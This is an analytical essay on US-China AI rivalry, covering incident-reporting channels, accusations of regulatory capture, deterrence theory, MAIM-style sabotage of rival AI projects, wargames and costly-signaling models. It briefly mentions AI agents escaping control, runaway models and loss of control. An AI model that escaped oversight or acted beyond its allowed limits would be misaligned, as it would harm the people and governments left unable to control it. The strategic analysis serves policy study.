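Under an incident-reporting rule, each government would tell the other when an AI system in its country caused or nearly caused serious harm across a border. An early warning could keep the other government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommends that the two countries explore a similar arrangement, especially for incidents whose cause is uncertain. Xiao warns that AI systems work so fast that officials will have little time to find out whether an incident was deliberate.

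The rule would have drawbacks even though it would not stop either side from training or selling anything. The leader runs more of the most advanced systems, so it would probably have more accidents to report, and each report could reveal what its models can do. A follower might have fewer accidents but more to hide about each one. If a Chinese company lost control of a model running on rented American chips in Thailand, an honest report could lead Washington to cut off the chips.

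Even safety talks can look like espionage. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argued that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. They were trying to persuade Americans that the talks were worthwhile, but a Chinese security official could use the same argument against taking part.

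Governments could reduce the risk by limiting what they report. They might disclose which foreign networks an incident affected, whether the system was still running and whether anyone had ordered the action, but not how the model worked or where the company trained it. A government could still keep quiet or lie, perhaps by blaming a runaway model for an attack it had ordered. Kendra Schaefer, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, thinks China's handling of Covid-19 suggests that it would become secretive after a major AI incident, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

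| Proposal | Helps the leader if | Helps the follower if |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute threshold** | The cap is below what the leader has already built and existing models are exempt, or testing costs both the same | The cap lets the follower draw level, or only the leader's models need testing |
| **Mutual slowdown** | The follower was catching up | The leader was pulling away, or the follower cheats |
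| **Incident reporting** | Reports reveal the follower's weak points or hidden projects | The leader has more incidents to report and reveals more in each |

Incident reporting is the hardest of the three to read as a bid for advantage, because it doesn't change who is ahead and its likely burdens fall on both sides. It is also the easiest to start small. At their Washington summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents but did not agree to slow anything down, as the American think tank SCSP noted in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). This one agreement is weak evidence that suspicion explains why they accepted one and not the other, since governments also give up much less by opening a channel than by slowing down, though a channel would do much less to prevent an accident.

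### Each country names the other

The Associated Press account, published a week before that summit, describes two governments that each see the other as the obstacle to making AI safe. Trump warned that regulation could let China surpass the United States. Sacks said that China had already rejected a slower pace and that Americans should not "hand the whole ball game to China". China accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to monopolize the AI industry.

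Much of the Chinese criticism focused on Amodei's call to pace the frontier, which Global Times described as a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. That reading had some basis in what Amodei wrote. He said a global slowdown would require China's cooperation, but he also wanted the United States to keep its chip restrictions to slow China's progress. In the numerical example, this is like asking both sides to halve their pace and then limiting the follower further. Amodei's fear of authoritarian powers gives him a security reason to want the restrictions, but they would still help preserve the American lead.

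Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Washington had already cited national security to justify blacklists and export controls, so Chinese officials could expect it to use AI safety in the same way. Yuyuan Tantian also said that the United States must show that safety rules bind its own companies equally before substantive talks can begin.

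Comparisons with nuclear arms control may add to the suspicion. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged Washington and Beijing to talk as the Americans and Soviets had during the Cold War, when the rivals recognised shared dangers. But the comparison might remind a Chinese official of the nuclear treaty that Beijing once saw as protecting a superpower monopoly.

Some Chinese scholars say their own country is not purely a defender. Qi Haotian writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that military AI is more than a simple security dilemma because China and the United States both want to use it to produce changes in their own favour. If he is right, each side's suspicion of the other's proposals is partly justified, at least for rules that would affect military uses.

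### Trump at the United Nations

On 21 September, three days before he received Xi in Washington, Trump wrote on social media, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" He added that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and he would keep it that way, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. The next day he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said the government would encourage the technology and watch it through the Department of Justice.

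No rule can look neutral to someone who thinks the winner takes everything. If a safety test delays American companies by a month, that person will care more about the delay than the test. Trump also dismissed the danger, comparing those who warn that AI will kill people to those who warned about climate change. He therefore had the same reason as China's sceptics to suspect that people who proposed a rule had another motive.

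The leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China signed the call, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. China's ambassador told the Security Council on 23 September that he wanted a global framework based on consensus. Requiring consensus would let China block any rule it disliked, though the United States could do the same.

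### China's plan and its world body

On 26 July 2025, a few days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, China released one of its own proposals for governing AI at a conference in Shanghai. The proposal describes AI as an "international public good that benefits humanity" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025)).

China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that month. It was established a year later in Shanghai with 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia. Xi presented it as a response to what developing countries wanted, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres, who attended, said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI alone. China offered 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five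 years. KBC's *China positions itself as a leader in global AI governance* notes that the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea did not join.

Developing countries have their own reasons to want a global AI body like China's. The Indian Express article *In China's creation of new global AI body* notes that richer countries have used environmental standards, child labour and intellectual property as grounds for restricting trade or withholding technology. It warns that AI safety could become a similar pretext, and cites an American order that cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's new models in June 2026.

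Many Western observers see China's AI governance efforts as a bid for influence. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that the country that sets technical standards can strengthen its lead and give its companies an edge abroad. If other countries adopted Chinese standards, Chinese companies could sell their models more easily, while American companies would face higher costs and political dilemmas. For example, one Chinese safety benchmark includes a category for politically sensitive content such as territorial sovereignty. An American company that had to pass it to sell abroad might have to either give up the market or face criticism at home.

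Wong and Fedasiuk recommend that the United States help write global rules so that its interests are represented. A Chinese official could cite their article as proof that Americans treat safety rules as a way to gain an advantage, just as Wong and Fedasiuk cite China's plan as proof that China does.

The two accounts of the Chinese body are compatible, because training places help the countries that receive them and also win China friends. A better test of the body is whether China ever accepts a rule from it that is costly to Chinese companies.

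### The same accusation inside the United States

China Daily called Amodei's proposal to pace frontier AI development a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium podcast. American critics had similarly accused his company and OpenAI for years of regulatory capture, or using regulation to shut out competitors.

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Licensing is the kind of rule that most obviously protects established companies, since a regulator can refuse a licence to a newcomer. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. Two years later David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to influence regulation, and blamed it for state laws he thought were damaging start-ups. Both accusers also had interests at stake. Meta gave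 away the weights of its models, which strict licensing might have stopped, and Sacks was defending an administration that opposed state regulation.

Altman replied in 2023 that OpenAI wanted rules for itself and for larger companies, not for small ones. Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted smaller companies from its main requirements.

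That law, which the governor signed in September 2025, places no duties as a developer on a start-up that never trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Developers above that threshold must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and summarise their risk assessments. The fines, of up to $1 million for each violation, also apply only to these large developers.

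These provisions make it hard to argue that the law shuts out start-ups. Critics could more plausibly suspect that it puts pressure on Anthropic's large competitors. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said that it and several other companies already did what the bill required, and that without the requirements, competition might tempt companies to do less. Anthropic therefore gave up little by accepting the law, while a large company with weaker practices would have to strengthen them. That helps Anthropic, but a safety advocate would also want the law to make such companies improve.

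A stricter California bill in 2024 would have required developers of the largest models to test them and made it easier to hold the developers liable. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that such rules should be national. Anthropic first asked for changes, including weaker powers for the state to act before any harm occurred, and then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. These responses are hard to explain as simple regulatory capture, since a company that wanted high barriers to entry would have had little reason to resist or weaken the bill. But critics also have grounds to say that OpenAI favoured regulation in general and objected when a particular rule would have burdened it.

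By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for more oversight than their own government would accept. The day after Trump's speech, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Amodei and Altman were going to the UN to ask for the oversight Trump had rejected.

### What would show that a rule is sincere

A first test of a rule is whether it would burden its author, as Yuyuan Tantian demanded of the United States. But a company may willingly accept a burden that hurts its rivals more, a strategy the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in 1983 as raising rivals' costs. In the testing example, a leader pays $20 million and still gains, because a competitor pays the same amount from a budget a tenth as large. The test should therefore be whether the rule would weaken the author's position relative to its rivals.

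A leader could make that kind of sacrifice by agreeing to a cap that also covers its existing models, or by paying for smaller developers' tests. A follower could do so by agreeing to inspections that would reveal how far behind it is. If a rule's author refused every such change, even those that would leave people just as safe, others would have good reason to think the rule was mainly meant to gain an advantage.

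Support for a rule is also more credible if it continues after the supporter gains or loses the lead. China accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty after it had an arsenal to protect, so its later support is weak evidence that it valued the treaty for its own sake. Calls for common limits on AI would be easier to believe if Beijing still made them after Chinese companies took the lead, or if American companies still made them after falling behind.

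By these standards, Amodei's proposal is mixed. Anthropic would lose sales and perhaps its place at the frontier in a slowdown, while the chip restrictions he wants to keep would mainly burden China. Chinese companies have recently made some sacrifices too. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of a new model and that Tencent published an 81-page safety document with outside evaluations. Alibaba kept its most powerful version closed, but this is weaker evidence because a closed model can also be more profitable. Thorbecke adds that the Communist Party has little interest in letting machines run out of control if they might threaten its grip on power. If so, Beijing could want strict rules for reasons unrelated to holding back the United States.

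However, a rule's author can fail all these tests and still be sincere. Someone who believes people are safe only while their own side leads will honestly propose rules that keep it in the lead. A Chinese official could accept that Amodei means what he says about the dangers of AI and still have good reason to reject the chip restrictions.

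## How threats fail and when fear invites a first strike

A government that suspects a rival of wanting to expand will usually threaten it before using force. Deterrence theory gives some reason to expect the threat to work. People take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, so the defender of the status quo should be more determined than the challenger, and the challenger should back down. But if both sides believe they are the defender, each expects the other to back down.

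### Both expect the other to yield

Suppose two governments are in a dispute over compute, and each must either stand firm or concede. Standing firm gains 10 if the rival yields and costs 15 if it does not, while conceding is worth 0. Each government thinks it is the defender and puts the chance of the rival yielding at 70%. Standing firm then looks worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15, or +2.5. If the true chance is 30%, it is worth −7.5. (These figures, like the others in this section's examples, are illustrative.)

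Standing firm is the better choice only if the rival is more than 60% likely to yield, so a smaller mistake, such as estimating a 55% chance at 70%, would also do harm. If both governments reason in exactly this way, both stand firm, which means the true chance of either yielding was zero, and each loses 15.

Leaders are also likely to be too sure of their estimates, as Jervis argued in *Deterrence and Perception*. He cites experiments in which people gave ranges they were 90% certain contained the right answer, but most people's ranges contained it only about 75% of the time. People also avoid seeing the drawbacks of a policy they favour. A leader who dreads conceding tends to convince himself that standing firm carries little risk. He would not knowingly gamble on a 30% chance of success, but he may come to believe that the chance is 70%.

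### Who is the challenger?

The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein thought this difficulty also undermined research on deterrence. To test whether threats work, a scholar has to label one state the challenger and the other the defender, then see whether the challenger backed down. In a 1990 article, Lebow and Stein re-examined a well-known list of cases and rejected most of them. They argued that often there was too little evidence that the supposed challenger had meant to attack, or it was hard to tell which state was the challenger and which the defender.

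In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, President Kennedy saw the Soviet missiles in Cuba as an unprovoked challenge. In a later book, Lebow and Stein describe the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, as trying to protect Cuba from an American invasion and to answer the American missiles in Turkey. Jervis adds that American leaders thought Moscow already knew they would not tolerate the deployment, so they saw no need to make a great effort to deter it and were surprised when it happened.

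A friendly third country may also disagree about which side is the defender. In 1907 and 1908 President Theodore Roosevelt portrayed his dispute with Japan as tense, expecting Britain to help by restraining Tokyo. British officials thought Washington needed the warning, and Britain became less willing to cooperate against Japan. American officials could face the same problem over chips. A Southeast Asian government whose data centres lose their Chinese customers under the remote-access rule may well decide that Washington is the side changing the terms.

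### Threats that are too small

According to Jervis, a state facing a threat often fears that it will suffer grave losses if it does nothing. The state making the threat usually assumes instead that its adversary is tempted by a possible gain. Japan in the autumn of 1941 and China in the autumn of 1950 both expected that holding back would badly weaken their established positions. American leaders did not see this, so they underestimated how large and credible their threats needed to be. Because they expected deterrence to succeed, they also did not seriously compare the losses they would suffer in a war with those they would suffer by making concessions.

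The numbers from the first example show that such a threat can be far too small. Suppose the adversary sees a 30% chance that the threatening state will yield, in which case the adversary gains 10. If conceding costs the adversary nothing, a punishment of just over 4 is enough to make it concede. If it thinks conceding would cost it 10, the punishment must be above 18.6, more than four times as large. A government that threatens a punishment of 10 because it thinks it faces an opportunist will be surprised when the adversary refuses, and will probably take the refusal as evidence of ambition.

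The state might then threaten more. As in the deterrence model, a large enough threat can still work, but only if the adversary's fear of conceding does not grow too fast. In this example, a larger threat backfires if each extra point of punishment makes conceding look worse by more than 0.7 points. That could happen if the adversary concludes that a state willing to threaten so much would use any concession to demand another.

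The adversary may also misjudge the punishment itself. Japan's leaders knew that attacking Pearl Harbor meant war with the United States, but many of them expected a limited war followed by a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia. Jervis suspects that this error was partly wishful thinking. They found accepting the American demands intolerable, and they could avoid doing so only by believing that the war would be short.

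Subtle threats may be even harder to get across. In 1965, as the United States decided which troops to send to Vietnam, a senior Pentagon official objected to sending Marines because their tanks would suggest that the Americans meant to stay. He preferred an airborne brigade without heavy equipment, as a sign to Hanoi that the Americans might leave if the two sides reached a settlement. Jervis doubted that governments can usually convey such fine distinctions. An American official might hope that allowing sales of the H200 but not of Blackwell chips would show that Washington's aims are limited. A Chinese official who already believes that Washington is pursuing containment is unlikely to read it that way.

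It is also unclear what a government learns when its rival backs down. China could have concluded from the Busan truce that Washington gives way under pressure. But a state that has just retreated may be especially anxious not to do so again. In 1975, soon after leaving Indochina, the United States used force to free the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodian forces had seized, to show that it would still defend its interests. Jervis admitted that scholars knew remarkably little about whether observers expect a state that has backed down to retreat again or to stand firm.

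### Does AI favour the attacker?

When a threat fails, a government's decision whether to attack depends partly on the offence-defence balance. Whether AI favours offence or defence may depend on how much both sides have invested. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, argued in 2019 that in several kinds of conflict, including ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

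In a ground invasion, a few defenders cannot cover a long border, so an attacker can concentrate on a gap. The gaps disappear once there are enough troops to cover the whole border. Software works in a similar way. Suppose a program has ten flaws, an attacker and a defender search for them equally well, and the attacker gets in if it finds a flaw the defender has missed.

| Chance that each side finds any given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
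|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 99% | 9% |

If AI raises both sides from 1% to 50%, defenders will say it has made them much less safe. If it then raises both to 99%, they will be about as safe as they were at the start. So forecasts that AI will help attackers and forecasts that it will help defenders could both come true, at different times.

The later safety depends on the attacker and defender being roughly equally good at finding flaws. If the attacker finds 99% of flaws and the defender only 90%, the attacker gets in about 65% of the time. Defenders must also repair the flaws they find, which takes longer for a power station than for a website. So even a government that accepts Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument has reason to worry about a rival with slightly better models.

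### The claim of a decisive advantage

Some writers think AI could begin to improve itself so fast that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over all others. *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, mentions possible "wonder weapons" that could overwhelm a country's intelligence systems and cyber defences. A nuclear power would have most to fear from an AI that could find all its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence.

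James Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why costly wars should leave room for a settlement, doubts that AI could make it safe to attack a nuclear-armed rival's arsenal. His essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) argues that a nuclear state could, among other countermeasures, build decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its systems off computer networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. The attacker could never rehearse the real operation. Even a country with a huge lead in wealth and conventional forces therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If a strike destroyed 99% of a state's 300 warheads, three would remain, and few leaders would accept losing three cities.

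Jervis had raised a similar doubt in the early 1980s, when some Americans feared a Soviet strike on their missile silos. Their calculations assumed that hundreds of missiles would work together as planned and be as accurate as they were on a test range.

The strongest objection to Fearon comes from the definition of superintelligence. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung raise it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They compare people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to think that disarming a nuclear state is possible. Fearon's argument also doesn't cover everything a government might worry about. A country whose warheads are safe could still lose markets, allies and influence,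 and Fearon himself expects AI to help small groups make weapons of mass destruction and subvert societies.

### A closing window

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in the same collection that a false belief in a decisive advantage could still start a war, because leaders act on what they expect the technology to do. Another contributor, Miles Brundage, warns that a state which thinks its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first".

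Suppose a government believes there is a 60% chance that its rival will soon gain a decisive advantage, which would do the government 100 units of harm. Attacking the rival's data centres would bring the government 30 units of harm, from retaliation and other effects, and would have a 60% chance of preventing the advantage. The expected harm from waiting is 60 units, while the expected harm from attacking is 30 plus 40% of 60, or 54, so the government attacks. If the rival's real chance of gaining the advantage was 10%, the expected harm was 10 units from waiting and 34 from attacking.

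A government that doubts its evidence would normally want to learn more before attacking. Suppose an attack would work just as well in a year, and by then the government would know whether the danger was real. It would attack only if the danger was real, at a loss of 70, so waiting has an expected loss of 42 and is clearly better than attacking now. But if the rival is moving its computers underground and an attack next year would be useless, the expected loss from waiting is 60 again, so the government attacks now even though it knows its evidence is poor.

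Mueller lists hardening and concealment among the ways to discourage an attack. They should help once they are complete, but until then they can give the other side a reason to attack before the work is finished. A state may be burying its data centres only because it fears an attack, while its rival concludes that it has something to hide.

Fear of a weapon can make a government more cautious rather than prompt it to attack. In the 1930s British leaders believed that Germany would destroy London from the air at the start of a war. They overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25, according to Jervis, and Germany had neither the plans nor the aircraft for such a campaign. The fear made Britain more cautious, which Jervis calls self-deterrence. One likely reason is that the British thought Germany already had the weapon, so they expected a war to bring immediate bombing.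 By contrast, a government that expects a rival to have such a weapon in two years has a reason to act before then.

Several British groups found the mistake useful. The air force owed its independence to the idea that bombing wins wars. Supporters of appeasement could use it to argue that war would be too destructive, and their opponents could use it to argue for more aircraft. Belief in a decisive AI advantage may survive for a similar reason, since it helps companies seeking investment, officials who want tighter export controls and campaigners who want the race stopped.

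Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about how fast countries should move. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but in 2026 both governments were moving towards closing off their strongest models.

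### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that states use this fear to restrain each other. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and each state would hold back because it expects this.

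Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present this partly as a forecast. As Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, and therefore to stop it by force, with cyberattacks on data centres and even physical strikes on computing and power supplies. They also worry about the alternative, a race in which officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

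The arrangement would be much less stable if each state mistakenly saw itself as the only defender. Suppose the United States scores 100 on some measure of capability and China, which is catching up, scores 90. American officials decide that a new Chinese project is a bid for dominance, and the United States sabotages it, cutting China's score to 45. American officials think they have preserved the balance, but Chinese officials see an American bid for dominance, because the gap has grown from 10 to 55 and the American project is still running. If China had instead sabotaged the American project and cut the American score to 50, China would have led by 40, and Americans would have drawn the same conclusion about China.

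Sabotage could leave the two sides level only if the attacker controlled the damage very precisely or also stopped its own project. The rule doesn't help, because under it each state should attack an aggressive bid for dominance, and each thinks only the other could make one. Bessent would presumably describe a large American project as protection against China, and Chinese officials would describe a large Chinese one as exercising a right to develop.

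### What the critics say

Many objections to MAIM start from its comparison with nuclear weapons. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as an analogue of mutual assured destruction in which states answer a bid for dominance with preventive sabotage. This differs greatly from nuclear deterrence, in which a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a state has to attack first, because of what a rival is building and might later do with it.

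Deterrence requires a line that both sides can recognise before anyone crosses it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, argued in 2025 that the proposal would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. A missile launch is easy to define, but a company can move in small steps from using AI to write code to letting AI design its successor. A line drawn early in that process forbids work that companies already do, while one drawn late may leave rivals no time to respond.

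AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states can deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, 2025). Such a threat is weak if a state cannot see how far its rival has got, or cannot be sure that an attack would stop it. Damaged data centres can be rebuilt, and a copy of the model may survive elsewhere. Specialists disagree about whether cyberattacks alone would be enough, and if they were not, the next step would be to bomb a country with nuclear weapons.

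Mueller notes that a large air strike would be obvious, whereas cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination could remain hidden, which makes it hard to threaten the culprit with punishment. Secrecy also makes it easy to blame someone who did nothing. Once two governments have announced that they may sabotage each other's projects, an ordinary fire in a data centre will look suspicious.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later published a response to their critics. Supporters can fairly say that governments will think about sabotage whether or not anyone names it, and that they would do better to discuss the limits beforehand. The criticisms are stronger against the claim that threats of sabotage would keep the peace than against the forecast that states will consider them.

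RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* supports that forecast with game theory. It starts with a single round between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding wonder weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. These results don't require either side to misread the other. However, the single-round result follows from modelling the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and need not hold if the race is a trust dilemma.

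### Testing the fear in games

Nobody has yet attacked a rival's AI project to preserve the balance of power, so researchers study the possibility through games in which people play the governments.

In the game Intelligence Rising, typically four teams play the leading actors in the AI race, including governments such as China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI. The game's developers said they had become more concerned about this over time. Attacking the chip supply would probably not solve the problem, since disruptions in these games slowed AI progress without stopping it and made relations less stable.

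*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises on how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants recommended a more aggressive response if they thought AGI would give a lasting benefit to whoever had it first. That response would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, in which somebody might have questioned this belief.

*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes another RAND game, Breakwater, built to study when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other's AI programmes, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND calls its findings so far initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they do not yet establish how often competitors attack or why.

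Games like these can show that sensible people find a path to war plausible, but they are poor evidence of how likely that path is. Players know that the subject is an AI race, have a few hours to fill, and face no real danger if they choose badly.

### Would a nuclear power really attack?

Rendall and his co-authors give three reasons for doubt. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. Finally, China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over work that looks harmless. For this last point they cite Wildeford and Delaney, and Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's RAND study of preventive attack.

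The first reason may be weakening. Bessent and Trump both describe the AI race as a contest that a country must not lose, although their statements don't show a belief in superintelligence as researchers define it. Rendall and his co-authors also think that companies' use of coding agents may already show the early stages of AI improving itself. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were clearly in the middle of such a feedback loop. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and that a race could also worsen a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories.

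The RAND study found that the risk of attack depends heavily on whether leaders believe AI could become very powerful. The newsletter Import AI infers that experts who explain to officials how much AI could change may be making a preventive attack more likely. If the experts keep quiet, though, officials may overlook the danger of losing control of AI. Rendall et al. see the same trade-off, since the complacency that makes war less likely also leads states to underestimate that danger.

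A government might avoid having to choose between attacking and waiting by preparing to withstand a rival's reaching AGI first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever gets to AGI first. In RAND's podcast about the strategy, *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger speaks of "self-induced fears" about what AGI will bring. In the example of the closing window, a rival's decisive advantage meant a loss of 100 for the government, and an attack made sense once the government thought that advantage more than 50% likely. If preparation cut the loss to 40, an attack would do the government more harm than it prevented, even if the government were certain that its rival was about to win.

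## How to tell a frightened rival from an ambitious one

A government can prepare for a rival's success without knowing whether that rival is frightened or ambitious. For most other decisions it needs to know, because a threat that would stop an ambitious rival can provoke a frightened one. Concessions can also backfire if the rival they were meant to calm is actually ambitious and sees a chance to gain more. Both sides may also want gains and have judged each other fairly accurately.

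### What if both sides want more?

In 1996 the political scientist Randall Schweller argued that security-dilemma theory leaves out the ambitious states that cause most of the trouble. He reasoned that if every state wanted only to keep what it had, none would need to fear the others or arm. When some states do want more, their neighbours are right to arm against them, and the resulting conflict is not caused by a misunderstanding.

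Both governments in the AI rivalry have declared goals that go beyond keeping what they have. The United States has spoken of "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, though a country can be safe without being unchallenged. China announced in 2017, when it was not yet leading, that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, argues that because both countries want changes in their own favour, their predicament is worse than an ordinary security dilemma.

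If Schweller and Qi are right, each side is correct when it sees ambition in the other but may not recognize its own, since American and Chinese officials both describe their ambitions as protection.

Schweller's argument has a gap, because states that want only safety can still fear each other, and they usually don't know that about each other. The two governments that each saw a 10% chance of facing an expander both armed, although neither was one. Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, replied in 1997 that security seekers should be able to prove that they want only safety, so two of them should seldom end up fighting. If he is right, that closes part of the gap, because a long and bitter rivalry is evidence that at least one side wants more.

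Fear can also produce goals that look like ambition. Bessent and Gao each said that their own country had to lead so that the other could not dominate. Qi describes the same pattern between the two armed forces and warns that the two could "win the race but lose security". Both fear falling behind, so both invest faster, and each new deployment puts pressure on the other side to match it. American commanders have tried to signal restraint and China has repeatedly said it doesn't want an AI arms race, but neither is willing to look weak.

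### Afraid and ambitious at once

In *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, Van Jackson, who worked in the Pentagon under President Obama, doubts that either China or the United States is purely defensive. He writes that the Chinese army takes seriously Xi's demand that it be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, and that there is good reason to think the United States, too, might want to overturn parts of the existing order.

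Jackson finds it easier to classify people than states. Both governments have some officials who are plainly aggressive and others who are plainly defensive, and the defensive ones work in systems where nobody wants to seem weak or naive about the enemy. Fear can therefore drive the rivalry even if some of the people in charge are ambitious. He thinks neither country wants to launch a nuclear first strike, but each still fears the other's nuclear weapons and plans.

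Glaser, whose advice on greedy and insecure states appeared at the start, treats greed and fear as separate motives, so a state can have both. Such a state is hard to deal with because threats restrain its ambition but add to its fear, and concessions do the reverse. The safest response is to protect one's own position in ways that do not endanger the rival's. For example, if American companies guarded their model weights better, the weights would be harder for a Chinese thief to steal, without giving a frightened Chinese official a new reason to worry. Sabotaging a Chinese data centre might also protect the American lead, but it would confirm the official's fears.

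This advice works less well for chips. An export control that keeps chips out of Chinese weapons also keeps them out of Chinese hospitals, so the United States can't use it to restrain China's ambition without also adding to China's fear.

### The cost of guessing wrong

Suppose a government is deciding whether to lift chip restrictions on a rival. As an illustration, say it loses 30 if it lifts them and the rival is an expander. It loses 10 if it keeps them and the rival is a security seeker, because the rival stays afraid and keeps racing. A government that is 60% sure it faces a security seeker expects to lose 12 by lifting the restrictions and 6 by keeping them. It therefore keeps them, even though it thinks the rival is probably a security seeker. It would have to be more than 75% sure before lifting them.

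Two advisers can agree about a rival's likely motives and still recommend opposite policies, because they disagree about how much harm each mistake would do. Much of the argument between hawks and doves is about this. Someone who believes in a decisive AI advantage might put the harm from reassuring an expander at 100, and would need to be about 91% sure that the rival is a security seeker before lifting the restrictions. Someone who thinks a race could end in a loss of control over AI might put the harm from frightening a security seeker at 30, equal to the original figure for reassuring an expander, and would lift the restrictions at anything above 50%.

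The government could also lift a tenth of the restrictions and wait for a response. Suppose a security seeker would always return the gesture. If an expander never would, the government would lose only 3 when facing one, and its expected loss would fall to 1.2. But an expander might return the gesture to get the rest of the restrictions lifted. If half of all expanders did so, the expected loss would be 6.6, slightly worse than keeping every restriction. A small first step therefore helps only if returning it would require most expanders to give up more than they are willing to.

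### A concession an expander would not copy

Kydd worked out when this condition holds. In models he published in 2000 and 2005, two sides deal with each other twice, and each can cooperate or refuse both times. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out a version with the following payoffs:

| Outcome for one side | Security seeker | Expander |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
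| It refuses while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both refuse | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other refuses | −1 | −1 |

Security seekers and expanders lose the same amount if the other side exploits them. But an expander who cooperates also gives up a chance to exploit the other side, which a security seeker doesn't want. The expander therefore always gives up more by cooperating, and a costly signal works because of this difference.

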